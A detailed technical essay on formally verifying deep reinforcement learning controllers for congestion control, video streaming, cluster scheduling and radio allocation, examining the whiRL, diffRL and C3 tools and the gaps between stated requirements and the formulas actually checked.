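- A bounded liveness property requires that something good happens within a fixed number of steps. It is useful when the input includes a counter, because then no state ever repeats and there are no loops to find.

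whiRL checks these properties by bounded model checking, which considers only runs of k states. It puts k copies of the network side by side, gives each copy its own inputs, and adds the transition relation as constraints between neighbouring copies. The verifier Marabou then treats the whole as one large network. For a safety property with initial states I and bad states B, it searches for states x₁ to xₖ that satisfy

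I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)).

For liveness, the last part instead requires that no state is good and that xₖ equals an earlier state, which closes the loop. Bounded liveness drops the loop requirement and only requires that no state is good from a chosen position onwards.

The toy video player, which picks high quality above 5 Mbit/s, illustrates the bound k. Suppose throughput starts at 2 Mbit/s or less and can change by at most 1 Mbit/s from one chunk to the next, and the operator wants the player to stay on low quality. In a run of four states, throughput reaches at most 5 Mbit/s, so there is no violation for k = 4. For k = 5, the verifier can return the run 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which ends with the player picking high quality.

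Suppose real connections change by at most 0.5 per chunk, so the model of the environment is too permissive. The proof for k = 4 is still valid, because the verifier searched every real run along with some impossible ones. But the counterexample is spurious, because no real connection climbs that fast and the player cannot pick high before the eighth chunk. When Eliyahu and colleagues cannot describe the environment exactly, they deliberately let T allow too much. They can then rely on the proofs, but someone has to check whether each counterexample could really occur. If T allowed too little, the verifier could miss real violations and report a proof.

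The worst-case effort of checking a run grows exponentially with its length, from 2ⁿ for one copy of a network with n units to 2ᵏⁿ for k copies. The method is practical here because the networks are small (48 units in Aurora, 384 in Pensieve and 20 in DeepRM) and because successive inputs overlap. Ten copies of Aurora have 300 inputs, but each state repeats most of the previous one's measurements, so only 57 inputs can vary independently.

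### Aurora: never stuck, but able to slow down forever

Sending data too fast causes delays and lost packets, and sending it too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora's neural network adjusts the sending rate using three measurements, which whiRL's version records for each of the last ten steps. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest delay so far, the latency gradient shows whether the delay is rising or falling, and the sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive.

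*Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents Aurora, whose network outputs a single number a. The sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a if a is positive or zero, and divides it by 1 − 0.025a if a is negative. An output of −1 at every step therefore halves the rate in about 28 steps. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) notes that this continuous output makes Aurora a different kind of controller from those that pick an action from a list.

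According to *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Aurora was trained on a simple network with one sender, one receiver and one link between them. A controller on the internet may face almost any history of network conditions, for instance after a route changes or other traffic arrives. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore let their runs start from any state.

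They wrote four properties. In the table, "excellent" means that all ten latency gradients are between −0.01 and 0.01, all latency ratios are between 1.00 and 1.01, and all sending ratios are exactly 1. "Heavy loss" means the same limits on latency but sending ratios of at least 2, so at most half of the packets arrive.

| Intuition | Conditions | Output that violates it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
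| Does not get stuck at its current rate | Excellent | 0 at every step of a loop | No violation up to k = 10 |
| Eventually raises its rate | Excellent | 0 or negative at every step of a loop | Violated at k = 2 |
| Lowers its rate | Heavy loss | 0 or positive in a single state | Violated at k = 1 |
| Eventually lowers its rate | Heavy loss | 0 or positive at every step of a loop | No violation up to k = 8, then timeouts |

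The formula for the requirement that Aurora does not get stuck in excellent conditions rules out only an output of exactly 0 throughout a loop. A network that lowers its rate at every step satisfies it, and so does one that always outputs 0.0001, although its rate would take about 277,000 steps to double. An engineer who learned only that Aurora does not get stuck in excellent conditions would probably expect it to search for unused capacity.

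The requirement to raise the rate eventually differs from this one only in that negative outputs also count toward a violation. In whiRL's counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. This can go on indefinitely because slowing down on an uncrowded link leaves the three measurements as good as before, and the rate is not one of them. After 100 steps with an output of −1, the rate has fallen to about a twelfth of its starting value, but the network can still be receiving the same input.

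The two results may even imply that the network does this on every steady, excellent connection. In a steady history, all ten sets of measurements are identical. If the next set is also the same, the state repeats, so an output of 0 would count as being stuck. whiRL found no such state. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so it cannot go from negative to positive without being 0 somewhere in between. The output must therefore have the same sign on all steady, excellent histories. In the general formula, a loop with k = 2 is a state that follows itself, so the counterexample is one of these histories, and its output is negative. Eliyahu and colleagues do not make this argument. They also describe loops of length 2 in which the measurements alternate between two sets of values, and if their counterexample is of that type, the conclusion does not follow.

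The counterexample may also be spurious. The transition relation requires each history to be the previous one shifted by one place, but it does not connect the latency gradient with the latency ratio. The verifier could therefore consider a loop in which the delay rises at every step yet never exceeds its minimum by more than 1%. Eliyahu and colleagues do not give the measurements in their counterexample, so a reader cannot rule this out. Later work suggests that the behaviour is more than an artefact, at least for single decisions. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) treats Aurora's tendency to slow down in nearly perfect conditions as a fault to remove, and searches recorded traces for instances of it.

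Under heavy loss, the network sometimes holds its rate when it should lower it, but it lowers the rate at least once in every loop that whiRL could check. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a loop with seven large increases and one small decrease would also satisfy the formula. Measurements on a real connection also seldom repeat exactly. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that an endless run that never repeats could violate a liveness property, and that bounded model checking cannot find such a violation.

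The team's earlier work shows how easily the weaker requirement can be mistaken for the stronger one. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues checked whether a congestion controller called Custard, for which they cite the same 2018 paper, could get stuck at a rate far below the link's capacity. Their tool Verily searched for a state with a constant rate, constant latency and no losses in which the network would change nothing, and found none. They took this to imply "the system's correctness" and left more complex specifications to future work. A search for a repeating state could not have caught a version of Custard that kept slowing down, because Custard's inputs included its past sending rates and so would have been different each time.

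### Pensieve: a short film at the lowest bitrate

whiRL checks Pensieve over the streaming of a whole short video. The number of remaining chunks is one of the network's inputs and falls with every download, so Eliyahu and colleagues used bounded liveness. Each run starts after one chunk has arrived at the second-lowest bitrate.

The requirement for good conditions is that Pensieve should not choose the lowest bitrate every time if the buffer always holds at least 4 seconds of video and each 4-second chunk downloads in less than 4 seconds. The matching requirement for poor conditions is that Pensieve should not choose a bitrate above the lowest every time if the buffer holds only one chunk and each chunk takes longer than 4 seconds to download. whiRL found a violation in good conditions for every k from 2 to 8, but none in poor conditions. The longest violation is a 36-second video in which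 the network chose the lowest bitrate for all eight chunks it had to decide on.

The result for poor conditions would also hold for a player that always uses the lowest bitrate, and Pensieve behaves like that player in the counterexamples. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward, which penalises stalling heavily, and suggest a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth.

Both formulas are looser than their descriptions. Eliyahu and colleagues describe the requirement for poor conditions as not streaming at high bitrates, but a run that picks the highest bitrate seven times and the lowest once does not violate the formula. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues had tested a stricter requirement, that the network's next choice be the lowest bitrate again if the buffer was almost empty and recent downloads at that bitrate had been slow. Verily found violations. They do not contradict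 the later result, because the requirements and the networks differed, but an operator worried about stalls would need to know about both results.

The condition "each chunk arrives in less than 4 seconds" can also hold on a poor connection. At Pensieve's lowest bitrate, 300 kbit/s, any throughput above 300 kbit/s satisfies it. At 310 kbit/s, a chunk at the next bitrate, 750 kbit/s, would take almost 10 seconds, so staying at the lowest is correct. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs in their counterexamples did call for a higher resolution, so those connections were presumably faster, but their formula alone would not exclude slow ones.

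A more exact condition would have to relate throughput to download time, since their product is the chunk size, but Marabou does not accept products of variables. Kazak and colleagues instead ran 160 queries for each property, each with fixed download times and a matching range of throughputs. This avoids impossible combinations like those the decision maps may contain. However, it covers only the download times tried, so it can find violations but cannot prove there are none. In one of these tests, only the last chunk remained, the buffer was fairly full, and all recent chunks had arrived quickly at the highest bitrate. In 55 of the counterexamples, the network switched to the lowest bitrate.

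### DeepRM: a proof with two descriptions

DeepRM receives the cluster's current processor and memory use and a queue of waiting jobs, and either starts one of the jobs or waits. In the tests, the cluster has 10 units of each resource. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs all 10 units of each for 20 steps. Kazak and colleagues checked four safety properties, and Eliyahu and colleagues checked the same four.

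| Property | Cluster | Queue | Expected action | Verily, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half used | Five small jobs | Start one | Violated |
| 2 | Empty | One large job | Start it | Holds |
| 3 | Full | Five small jobs | Wait | Violated |
| 4 | Full | Five large jobs | Wait | Violated |

The 2021 results are ambiguous. Eliyahu and colleagues write that whiRL found counterexamples to properties 2, 3 and 4 and verified property 1. But they then say it proved that "if all system resources are free and there is a single large job" waiting, the network will schedule that job. That is property 2, so either the number or the description must be wrong.

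The 2019 results suggest that the number is wrong, because the property about the large job was the only one that held in them. This is not conclusive, since Kazak and colleagues tested the published network and Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own variant. Their code is public, and running the two queries again should settle the matter. The answer would tell an operator whether DeepRM always starts a small job when half the cluster is free and five are waiting, or whether the verifier found a case in which it leaves them all waiting.

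The properties for a full cluster serve the same purpose as the requirements for bad conditions in the other two systems, but violations here may be harmless. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a reader's blog summary of the paper of the same name that introduced DeepRM, explains that the network keeps making decisions within a time step until it chooses no job or a job that does not fit. If so, trying to start a job on a full cluster has the same effect as waiting, and the system does what people expect even though the network violates the property.

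Some counterexamples may also depend on how the program presents the cluster to the network. DeepRM's input is a kind of picture in which infinitely many values can represent "half used". Kazak and colleagues explain that this range exists for display, and they found that some of these values trigger bad decisions even when nothing else changes. Such a counterexample matters only if the program that draws the picture can produce those values. This is another instance of the embedding gap, and an engineer could read the code to check which values the program produces.

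### What the verifier was given

Eliyahu and colleagues advise readers to treat their negative results cautiously. The original Aurora uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that Marabou cannot handle, so they replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. The new version earned similar total rewards over many situations, but two networks with similar totals can still differ on a rare history, which is where verifiers tend to find counterexamples. For the same reason, none of the proofs carries over to the original Aurora.

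The versions of Pensieve and DeepRM trained for these tests are deterministic and always choose the highest-scoring option, whereas the originals choose at random, weighted by probability. This difference affects how serious Pensieve's violation is. If the original gave the lowest bitrate a probability of 60% at each of eight decisions, it would choose that bitrate all eight times in only about 1.7% of runs, while the deterministic version would do so in every run.

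Some of the systems also have hand-written rules that override the network when its output makes no sense. Eliyahu and colleagues note that a user could add these rules to the transition relation, so whiRL would check the network and its overrides together. They did not do this for the three systems. Their stated aim was to show what the tool can do for designers.

### Properties as acceptance tests

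One use that Eliyahu and colleagues propose for whiRL is deciding when training can stop. The designer writes down the properties the network must have and runs whiRL on it as training proceeds. The researchers tried this with Aurora over 7 training episodes and with Pensieve over 10. The two properties that the finished Aurora network satisfied, not getting stuck and eventually slowing down under heavy loss, already held after the first episode. The two it violated did not hold at any point. Pensieve also acquired the properties it ended up satisfying early in training.

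Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that the rewards punish certain situations so severely that the networks quickly learn to avoid them, and that more training on the same reward does not produce the rest of the expected behavior. If so, a designer who sees this test result should change the reward or write an override instead of training for longer.

Networks may satisfy the requirement not to get stuck without having learned to do so. The excellent conditions cover a tiny range of measurements, so a network's output will hardly change across them and is unlikely to be exactly 0. Even an untrained network might well pass. Running the verifier once before training would show whether a property requires any learning. A property that random weights already satisfy is a poor acceptance test.

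Counterexamples can also be used for training. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which uses Aurora as one of its cases, first adjusts the reward to discourage violations. If violations become rare in training but the verifier can still refute the property, the method adds a small number of generated counterexamples to the training data. This makes a badly chosen property more harmful, because the network learns to satisfy it even if nobody wants the behavior it requires.

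### Where the constants come from

Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of thresholds such as 0.01 and 1.01 "fairly ad hoc". With a latency ratio of 1.01 as the limit, a connection with a minimum delay of 50 milliseconds no longer counts as excellent above 50.5 milliseconds. For nearly perfect conditions, *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* accepts any sending ratio below 1.2, while whiRL's formula requires exactly 1. Few network engineers would call a ratio of 1.2 nearly perfect, since it means that one in six packets never arrives if all the missing packets are lost.

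A user can try several constants and see which ones make the property hold. whiRL 2.0 automates this as part of what Amir and colleagues call invariant inference. An invariant is a condition that holds in every initial state and that no transition can break. The system therefore never reaches a state that violates the invariant, so if every bad state violates it, the system is safe. Finding an invariant from scratch is hard, so the user supplies a template with one unknown number, and the tool searches for that number.

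Aurora violated the requirement to lower its rate under heavy loss, which covered sending ratios of at least 2. The tool looks for a higher threshold from which the requirement holds. Suppose the user sets 10 as the largest ratio of interest. The verifier finds a violation between 2 and 10, so the tool tests the upper half, from 6 to 10. If there is still a violation, it tests 8 to 10. If the requirement holds there, the threshold lies between 6 and 8, and the tool next tests 7 to 10. Halving works because a requirement that holds for every ratio from 8 upwards also holds for every ratio from 9 upwards. Seven halvings narrow the threshold to within 0.1.

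The engineer learns from this search at what level of loss the network is certain to slow down, and can judge whether that is acceptable without deciding in advance whether 2 is the right number. A threshold near 8 would mean that seven out of eight packets have to go missing before the network is certain to slow down, and a person could object to that without understanding the network. The code and the original experiments are public, in *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), so others can run the search with their own limits.

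whiRL 2.0 also removes the bound on the length of runs in some cases, by a method called k-induction. For a safety property this takes two proofs. One establishes that no run reaches a bad state within its first k states, and the other that k successive states without a bad one are never followed by a bad one. Together they cover runs of any length. For the two Aurora properties that whiRL had been unable to violate, Amir and colleagues list values of k of only 1 or 2, which suggests that complete proofs were within easy reach even though whiRL's own search had timed out at 9.

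Even with the search, the user must still choose most of the constants. A threshold for the sending ratio applies only while the latency ratios stay between 1.00 and 1.01 and the gradients stay within 0.01 of zero, as they would on a link that can queue few packets. On a link with a large queue, heavy loss comes with long delays, so the threshold does not cover Aurora's behavior there.

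## Requirements over whole ranges of network conditions

whiRL's requirements for Aurora and Pensieve apply in very good or very bad conditions, where it is fairly obvious what the network should do. Most connections are somewhere in between, and there even an expert may not know whether 1200 or 1850 kbit/s is the better choice. But the expert does know that a faster connection is no reason to lower the bitrate. diffRL, a tool that Zangooei, Weil and colleagues present in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), checks comparisons like this one over wide ranges of conditions. They tried it on Pensieve, on a version of Aurora that receives three steps of measurements instead of ten, and on CMARS, a network that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users.

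### Comparing two decisions

The diffRL team describes earlier requirements as point properties, which specify a state and the action expected in it. Each covers only a small neighbourhood around its state, and someone has to decide which points are worth checking. Developers of a classifier can take the points from labelled data, which give the right output for thousands of inputs. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such data, because nobody knows the best action in each state beforehand.

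This description is a little harsh on the earlier work. The proof about Pensieve's 1200 kbit/s option by Dethise and colleagues fixed only four of the 25 inputs, and whiRL's conditions were ranges, though narrow ones. Still, all of these properties name an action that the network must or must not take. What the diffRL team calls a symbolic property leaves the action open as well, and limits only how it may change when the state changes:

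for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, X is the range of states, and s is a change to the state, with a lower and an upper bound for each input. The function f compares the two resulting actions, and d is the tolerance.

For robustness, every input may move by up to ε in either direction, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. For monotonicity, a single input may rise by up to ε while the others stay fixed, and f measures how far the action moves in the wrong direction. For example, if the bitrate should not fall when throughput rises, f(y, z) should be y − z, the size of the drop.

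The paper has z − y instead. As written, this limits how far the bitrate may rise but permits any drop, so a player that always switched to the lowest bitrate when the connection improved would pass. The queries the team ran do forbid drops, so the error seems to be confined to the printed formula, though a verifier would have accepted either version.

In the toy video player, the properties for very slow and very fast connections allow a controller that picks high quality at 1.5 Mbit/s and low quality at 5.9 Mbit/s. A monotonicity property with zero tolerance, which compares choices at different speeds, rules out this controller because its choice falls from high to low somewhere between those two speeds. Writing this property does not require knowing the speed at which the player should switch to high quality.

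The same formula fits other expectations. Several inputs can change together, so one could require that a sender not speed up when loss and latency both rise. One could also compare two policies, such as the network and a simple baseline that people trust, and search for states in which they choose very different actions.

### Two copies of the network and a list of forbidden pairs

whiRL's copies of a network stand for successive moments. diffRL uses exactly two copies, which stand for alternative versions of the same moment, one receiving x and the other x + s. The difficulty is that the controller picks whichever option scores highest, and verifiers work best when they know in advance which option that is.

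*Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) used an earlier version of the method, which represented the choice with additional whole-number variables. The specialised verifiers' interfaces did not accept these, so the researchers used the general-purpose solver Gurobi. Gurobi took under a second on a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, but hours on wider ones.

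diffRL instead lists every pair of actions that would violate the property. For each pair (i, j), it asks a verifier whether any permitted x and s make i score highest in the first copy and j in the second. The property holds if this is impossible for every pair on the list, and a single possible pair violates it. Each query names its two winning options, so existing verifiers can handle it.

In the toy player, the only forbidden pair is high quality before a rise in throughput and low quality after it. If throughput may rise by up to 1 Mbit/s, the verifier looks for t and s, with s between 0 and 1, such that

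ReLU(t − 2) ≥ 3 and ReLU(t + s − 2) ≤ 3.

The first condition requires t to be at least 5 and the second requires t + s to be at most 5, so the only solution is t = 5 and s = 0. Both options score 3 there, so each counts as the highest. The verifier would therefore report a violation on a connection that has not changed.

The diffRL paper's general query also uses "less than or equal", so it would have the same problem, although the team's code may treat ties differently. The paper's proofs remain valid, but a reported violation is worth confirming by running the network on both inputs.

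### From an expectation to six forbidden drops

The diffRL team calls the expectation about throughput "Capacity Utilization" and states it roughly as an operator would: if the available throughput increases, the player should not select a lower bitrate. In the experiments, the measured throughput could rise by at most ε = 0.01, and the tolerance was d = 3 bitrate levels. The table shows which bitrate drops the resulting queries rule out.

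| Bitrate before the rise (kbit/s) | Forbidden afterwards | Lower, but permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4300 | 300, 750, 1200 | 1850, 2850 |
| 2850 | 300, 750 | 1200, 1850 |
| 1850 | 300 | 750, 1200 |
| 1200 | none | 300, 750 |
| 750 | none | 300 |

The queries rule out six of the 15 possible drops. Even if all six queries come back "safe", the player could still go from 4300 to 1850 kbit/s, cutting the bitrate by more than half, because the connection got slightly better. An operator who had read only the sentence about throughput would probably not expect this.

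The table also differs from the paper's definition, which counts a drop of "more than d levels" as a violation. With d = 3, only the three drops of four or five levels would count, but the six pairs listed in a footnote include the drops of exactly three levels.

The query counts for CMARS also fit the stricter reading. With 15 possible allocations and a tolerance of 8, 28 pairs differ by at least 8 in a given direction and 21 differ by more than 8. diffRL generated 28 queries. With 30 allocations and a tolerance of 16, the corresponding counts are 105 and 91, and diffRL generated 105. The counts alone do not quite settle the matter, because the paper also describes the allocations as running from zero to 15. That would make 16 allocations, and 28 pairs would then differ by more than 8. But the team also reports a shift of exactly 8 units as a violation. The property they checked is thus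 slightly stronger than the one they describe, which a reader can only find out by counting pairs.

The limit of 0.01 matters because the property lets the bitrate fall by two levels at each step, and these falls can add up. With zero tolerance, the limit would not weaken the property, since any large rise in throughput is a series of small ones, and a bitrate that never falls during a small rise never falls over the whole series. With a tolerance of two levels, a policy could lower the bitrate from 4300 to 1850, then to 750 and then to 300 while throughput rose by 0.03 in total, and still satisfy the property. If an input of 1 stood for 10 Mbit/s, as in the rescaled toy player, the player would have gone from its highest bitrate to its lowest while the connection improved by 300 kbit/s.

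Some tolerance is reasonable, because the team wants to allow for small, valid fluctuations and an operator might not care about a change of a single level. The 2023 study allowed no tolerance. It required that increasing an input by any amount never move the action in the wrong direction. Checking this for Pensieve would take 15 queries instead of six, which is not much of an obstacle, though the network would probably fail more of them.

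### Which part of the range a verdict covers

Verifiers often exceeded the limit of 600 seconds per query on the full range of inputs, so the team also ran its queries on smaller ranges. "Coverage" of 60% means that each input keeps the middle 60% of its range.

The results for Aurora depend on this setting. The team checked that neither more acknowledged packets nor lower latency turns a speed-up into a slow-down, and that small changes to any of the inputs do not reverse the direction of the speed change. At 70% coverage, all three verifiers proved all three properties. At 100%, Gurobi found violations of all three, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out, so the team would have missed the violations without Gurobi.

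The 70% figure for Aurora applies to each of its nine inputs separately, so the share of input combinations covered is 0.7 to the ninth power, or about 4%. For Pensieve's 25 inputs, 80% coverage per input comes to about 0.4% if all of them vary. These percentages are shares of the volume of the whole input space, which includes many combinations that never occur in real traffic, so the covered part could in principle contain most real connections.

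For Aurora, the proven region probably excludes ordinary uncrowded connections, where nearly every packet arrives and latency stays close to its minimum. One of Aurora's measurements is the number of acknowledged packets divided by the number sent. If this ratio ranges from 0 to 1, the middle 70% runs from 0.15 to 0.85, so the proofs cover only connections on which at least 15% of packets go unacknowledged. The cut also removes the bottom of the latency ratio's range, including its best value, 1.

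The cut has a similar effect on Pensieve's second monotonicity property, "Rebuffering Avoidance". An operator would expect the player to be more cautious when little video is buffered, so adding video to the buffer should not lower the bitrate. Most queries at 60% and 80% coverage were proved safe. With a 60-second buffer, 60% coverage means 12 to 48 seconds and 80% means 6 to 54, so the proofs leave out nearly empty buffers, where rebuffering is a risk. At full coverage, which includes them, many more queries ended as unknown.

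What counts as a violation is also somewhat unclear for Aurora. Its network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sender draws its next adjustment from that distribution. The team describes a violation as a mean of at least 0.25 before the change and at most −0.25 after it. The sender speeds up 69% of the time when the mean is 0.25 and slows down equally often when it is −0.25. The paper gives the probability of a speed-up followed by a slow-down as about 40%, but its own formula gives 0.69², or about 48%. If the mean stayed at 0.25, two independent draws would produce a speed-up followed by a slow-down 21% of the time.

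The paper also gives the condition as a formula, in which the first mean is at least 0.25 and the second is lower by more than 0.5. The two versions are not equivalent, because a mean that falls from 1 to 0.4 satisfies the formula even though the sender would still speed up most of the time. Depending on which version the team ran, the violations at full coverage could be reversals or just weaker accelerations. The property files are public, so anyone can check which version the team used.

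### A radio controller that jumps from 3 units to 29

CMARS works in a mobile network whose operator sells separate "slices" to groups of users with similar needs, each with a contract that guarantees a certain level of performance. It allocates units of radio capacity to each slice and is designed to meet the contracts with as few units as possible. Its 19 inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, include recent contract violations, signal quality, free capacity and demand from other slices. Zangooei helped develop CMARS, so at least one person who wrote the expectations knew the system well.

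Two of the expectations are monotonicity properties. A slice should not get more when the other slices need more, and it should not get less when its own signal gets worse (Channel Compensation). Zangooei and colleagues tested both without tolerance in 2023, on a network with one hidden layer and 30 possible allocations, and only Channel Compensation held. The 2026 version of this property for 30 allocations permitted a loss of 15 units, half of the total, in response to a slightly weaker signal, so saying that the property holds means something very different in the two papers.

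Even the strict version may not be what every operator wants. If a slice's users have almost no signal, even all the units may not be enough to honour the contract, and it could be sensible to give the capacity to someone else. A policy that did this would violate the property. The expectation is sound over most of the range but doubtful when the signal is very weak, and a requirement over the whole range covers that case too.

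The robustness results are more alarming. In one network with 30 possible allocations, moving the inputs by no more than 0.001 changed the allocation from 3 units to 29. This happened in a state with little traffic, few active devices and no recent contract violations. The 2023 study found a similar case, in which a change of 0.0001 moved the allocation by 16 units.

In a quiet cell, the jump to 29 might have little effect on other users, although the controller would still be using more units than it needs. A second counterexample, from a network with 15 allocations, looks more serious. Queues were about half full, many devices were active and some contracts had recently been violated, yet a small change cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. The score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so the switch did not result from a near-tie. An operator would want to know about such a cut even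 if it were rare.

The network that jumps from 3 to 29 is also one of the two the team singles out for the highest compliance, because verifiers proved a large fraction of its queries safe. But each query concerns only one pair of allocations, and one possible pair is enough to violate the property, so a network with 209 safe queries out of 210 is still not robust by the team's definition.

A query can also be reported safe for reasons unrelated to the expectation. If a network never gives some action the highest score, every pair containing that action is impossible. Pensieve rarely picks 1200 kbit/s, so if a retrained version never ranked it first, "4300 before, 1200 after" would count as safe however the network responded to throughput. This is close to vacuity, but the cause is the network's outputs rather than an unsatisfiable input condition.

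### What training does to the properties

The diffRL team also checked the throughput property on Pensieve at several points during training, beginning with random weights. For the larger of two versions, violations were more common early in training and proofs became more frequent later. A few violations remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe with further training. In whiRL's tests, the properties that a trained network satisfied had held since early in training. The diffRL results suggest that this pattern is not reliable, so proving a property for an early checkpoint does not guarantee that it holds for the deployed network.

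The two versions had 103,174 and 27,142 parameters and earned almost the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one produced about 45% fewer unknown results. Anyone who intends to prove something about the controller therefore has a good reason to try a small network first. The share of unknowns also varied a lot between checkpoints of the same network, so size is not the only factor.

More layers did not help CMARS either. Among the networks with 15 allocations, the three-layer network had substantially more violations and unknowns than the two-layer one.

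Reward also matters because, as the team acknowledges, a network with a constant output satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property. They therefore propose using these properties to check how controllers that already perform well in training generalise to other conditions. This excludes a controller that is constant everywhere, because it would earn a poor reward.

Monotonicity does not exclude a controller that stays constant when it should respond. whiRL found a version of Pensieve that chose the lowest bitrate for an entire short film on a good connection. If small input changes did not alter that choice, neither robustness nor monotonicity checks would have detected the fault. They would also miss Aurora slowing down at every step in excellent conditions, because the direction of its response never reverses. Finding such faults still takes requirements that specify an action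 in clear cases.

### Sorting the counterexamples

Wide ranges produce counterexamples in states that nobody had in mind, and someone has to interpret each one. If a counterexample is uncommon, or even shows desirable behaviour, the diffRL team suggests tightening the ranges to exclude it.

Some exclusions are easy to justify. The queries for Pensieve, like the decision maps, can combine inconsistent throughputs and download times. A video engineer can reject a counterexample that does this with simple arithmetic.

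Rarity is a weaker reason. The team describes its counterexamples to the CMARS monotonicity properties as corner cases that seem to be underrepresented in the training data but matter in operation. A state that is rare in the training data can still be common in use. For example, the quiet cell in which the allocation jumps from 3 to 29 units sounds like an ordinary cell at four in the morning. Calling it rare would require records from real cells, not only the training set.

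The third possibility is that the network is right and the property is too broad. In the team's example, a sender receives its last few bandwidth measurements and should slow down when bandwidth falls. If all the earlier measurements were rising, a single lower reading may be just a blip, and failing to slow down should not count as a fault. The user can correct the property by excluding all histories with a rising trend from the range X.

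That exclusion removes much more than blips. With three measurements, the earlier two "rise" whenever the second is higher than the first, which is true of half of all possible histories. These include a connection that went from 2 to 4 Mbit/s and then fell to 0.1, where an operator would want the sender to slow down. A narrower exclusion would apply only if the latest measurement was still close to the one before it.

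Each such exclusion makes the property easier to prove without changing the network. Aurora went from three violations to three proofs when its input ranges shrank from 100% to 70%. The team did this openly to see what verifiers could handle, but a developer under pressure to deliver a proof could do the same and report only the last result. A reader of that report would need the final ranges, the counterexamples that led to them, and the reason for excluding each one.

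It also helps to ask what will happen if an excluded state occurs anyway. A buffer cannot hold more than its capacity, so excluding larger values is safe. If a state is possible but unlikely, the operator could add a hand-written rule that takes over from the neural network when it occurs. Zangooei and colleagues mention this use of counterexamples in the 2023 paper, citing Eliyahu and colleagues. The rule then covers the excluded region, so the operator only needs a proof about the neural network outside it.

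### Training towards a property

When a counterexample shows a real fault, the developer has to repair the network. The 2023 and 2026 papers suggest adding counterexamples to the training data, penalizing violations during training, or building the network so that it can only be monotonic. The last option would guarantee the property, but it would also enforce a doubtful expectation everywhere, including for the slice whose users have almost no signal.

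*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), a framework since renamed *Canopy*, puts a verifier inside the training loop of a congestion controller. It builds on Orca, which combines a neural network with Cubic, a hand-written algorithm. Cubic calculates a congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once, and the neural network multiplies it by a factor between one quarter and four.

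Yang and colleagues had noticed two faults in Orca. Random noise of up to 5% in the measured delay could make it use far too small a window, and even without noise it sometimes kept overruling Cubic's sensible proposals and left the link mostly idle. They turned these observations into requirements:

- if the recent queueing delays are all in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow;
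- if they are all in the bottom quarter, the window must not shrink;
- noise of up to 5% must not change the window by more than 1%.

One controller was trained on the first two requirements together and another on the third. A window that never changes would satisfy all three requirements, so the ordinary reward for high throughput and low delay still makes up three quarters of each controller's training signal.

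The remaining quarter comes from the verifier. At each step it computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible change in the window, and the score is the share of that range that meets the requirement. Suppose the window must not grow and the computed change lies between −6 and +2. Six of the eight units are acceptable, so the score is 0.75. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this partial score can guide the controller before it fully meets the requirement. But the score is 0 whenever the whole range violates the requirement, so a controller that is slightly wrong everywhere gets no more guidance than one that is very wrong.

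The training worked fairly well. Yang and colleagues tested the controller on 22 recorded or constructed connections. At every step, they split the delay range into 50 pieces and called the step certified if the verifier could prove the requirement for all 50. The new controller was certified at 50% to 66% of steps for high delays and 62% to 71% for low delays, between 1.8 and 6.5 times as often as Orca. For noise, it was certified at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

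Yang and colleagues say that their training does not necessarily produce a proof for all network conditions, though an engineer who hears of a controller "with formal certificates" would probably expect one. Each certificate applies to a single moment, because the verifier varies only the queueing delay and keeps the other inputs at the values just measured. One of those inputs is a smoothed round-trip time, which would rise if queueing delays stayed high, so some certificates concern combinations that no connection would produce for long. The lack of a certificate at a given step doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because the computed ranges are wider than the true ones.

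Training on a property also changes what verifying it can show. The diffRL team treats violations as a sign of overfitting or other problems in training, which makes sense if the network was not trained on the property. Once the property is part of the reward, satisfying it shows that training achieved its target, but is much weaker evidence that the controller generalises well in other respects. That evidence has to come from measures the verifier did not score. Yang and colleagues found that their controller's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones, with comparable use of the available bandwidth.

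## Explanations used to check proofs, and proofs used to check explanations

A verifier checks only the properties that people specify. Researchers tried to prove that Pensieve never prefers 1200 kbit/s only because they had first seen it avoid that bitrate. Methods that explain a network's decisions can reveal such behaviour before anyone has written a property about it. But these explanations can be wrong, and a verifier is sometimes the best way to check them.

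### What 6,816 decisions revealed

In 2019, Dethise and colleagues ran the published Pensieve network on 142 recorded connections, streaming a 48-chunk video over each. They recorded the probabilities of all six bitrates at every decision, compared them with what they knew about streaming, and noticed that 1200 and 2850 kbit/s were missing from the network's choices. In 77% of decisions, one bitrate had a probability above 95%, so on these connections a proof about the most probable bitrate is nearly a proof about the one the player picks.

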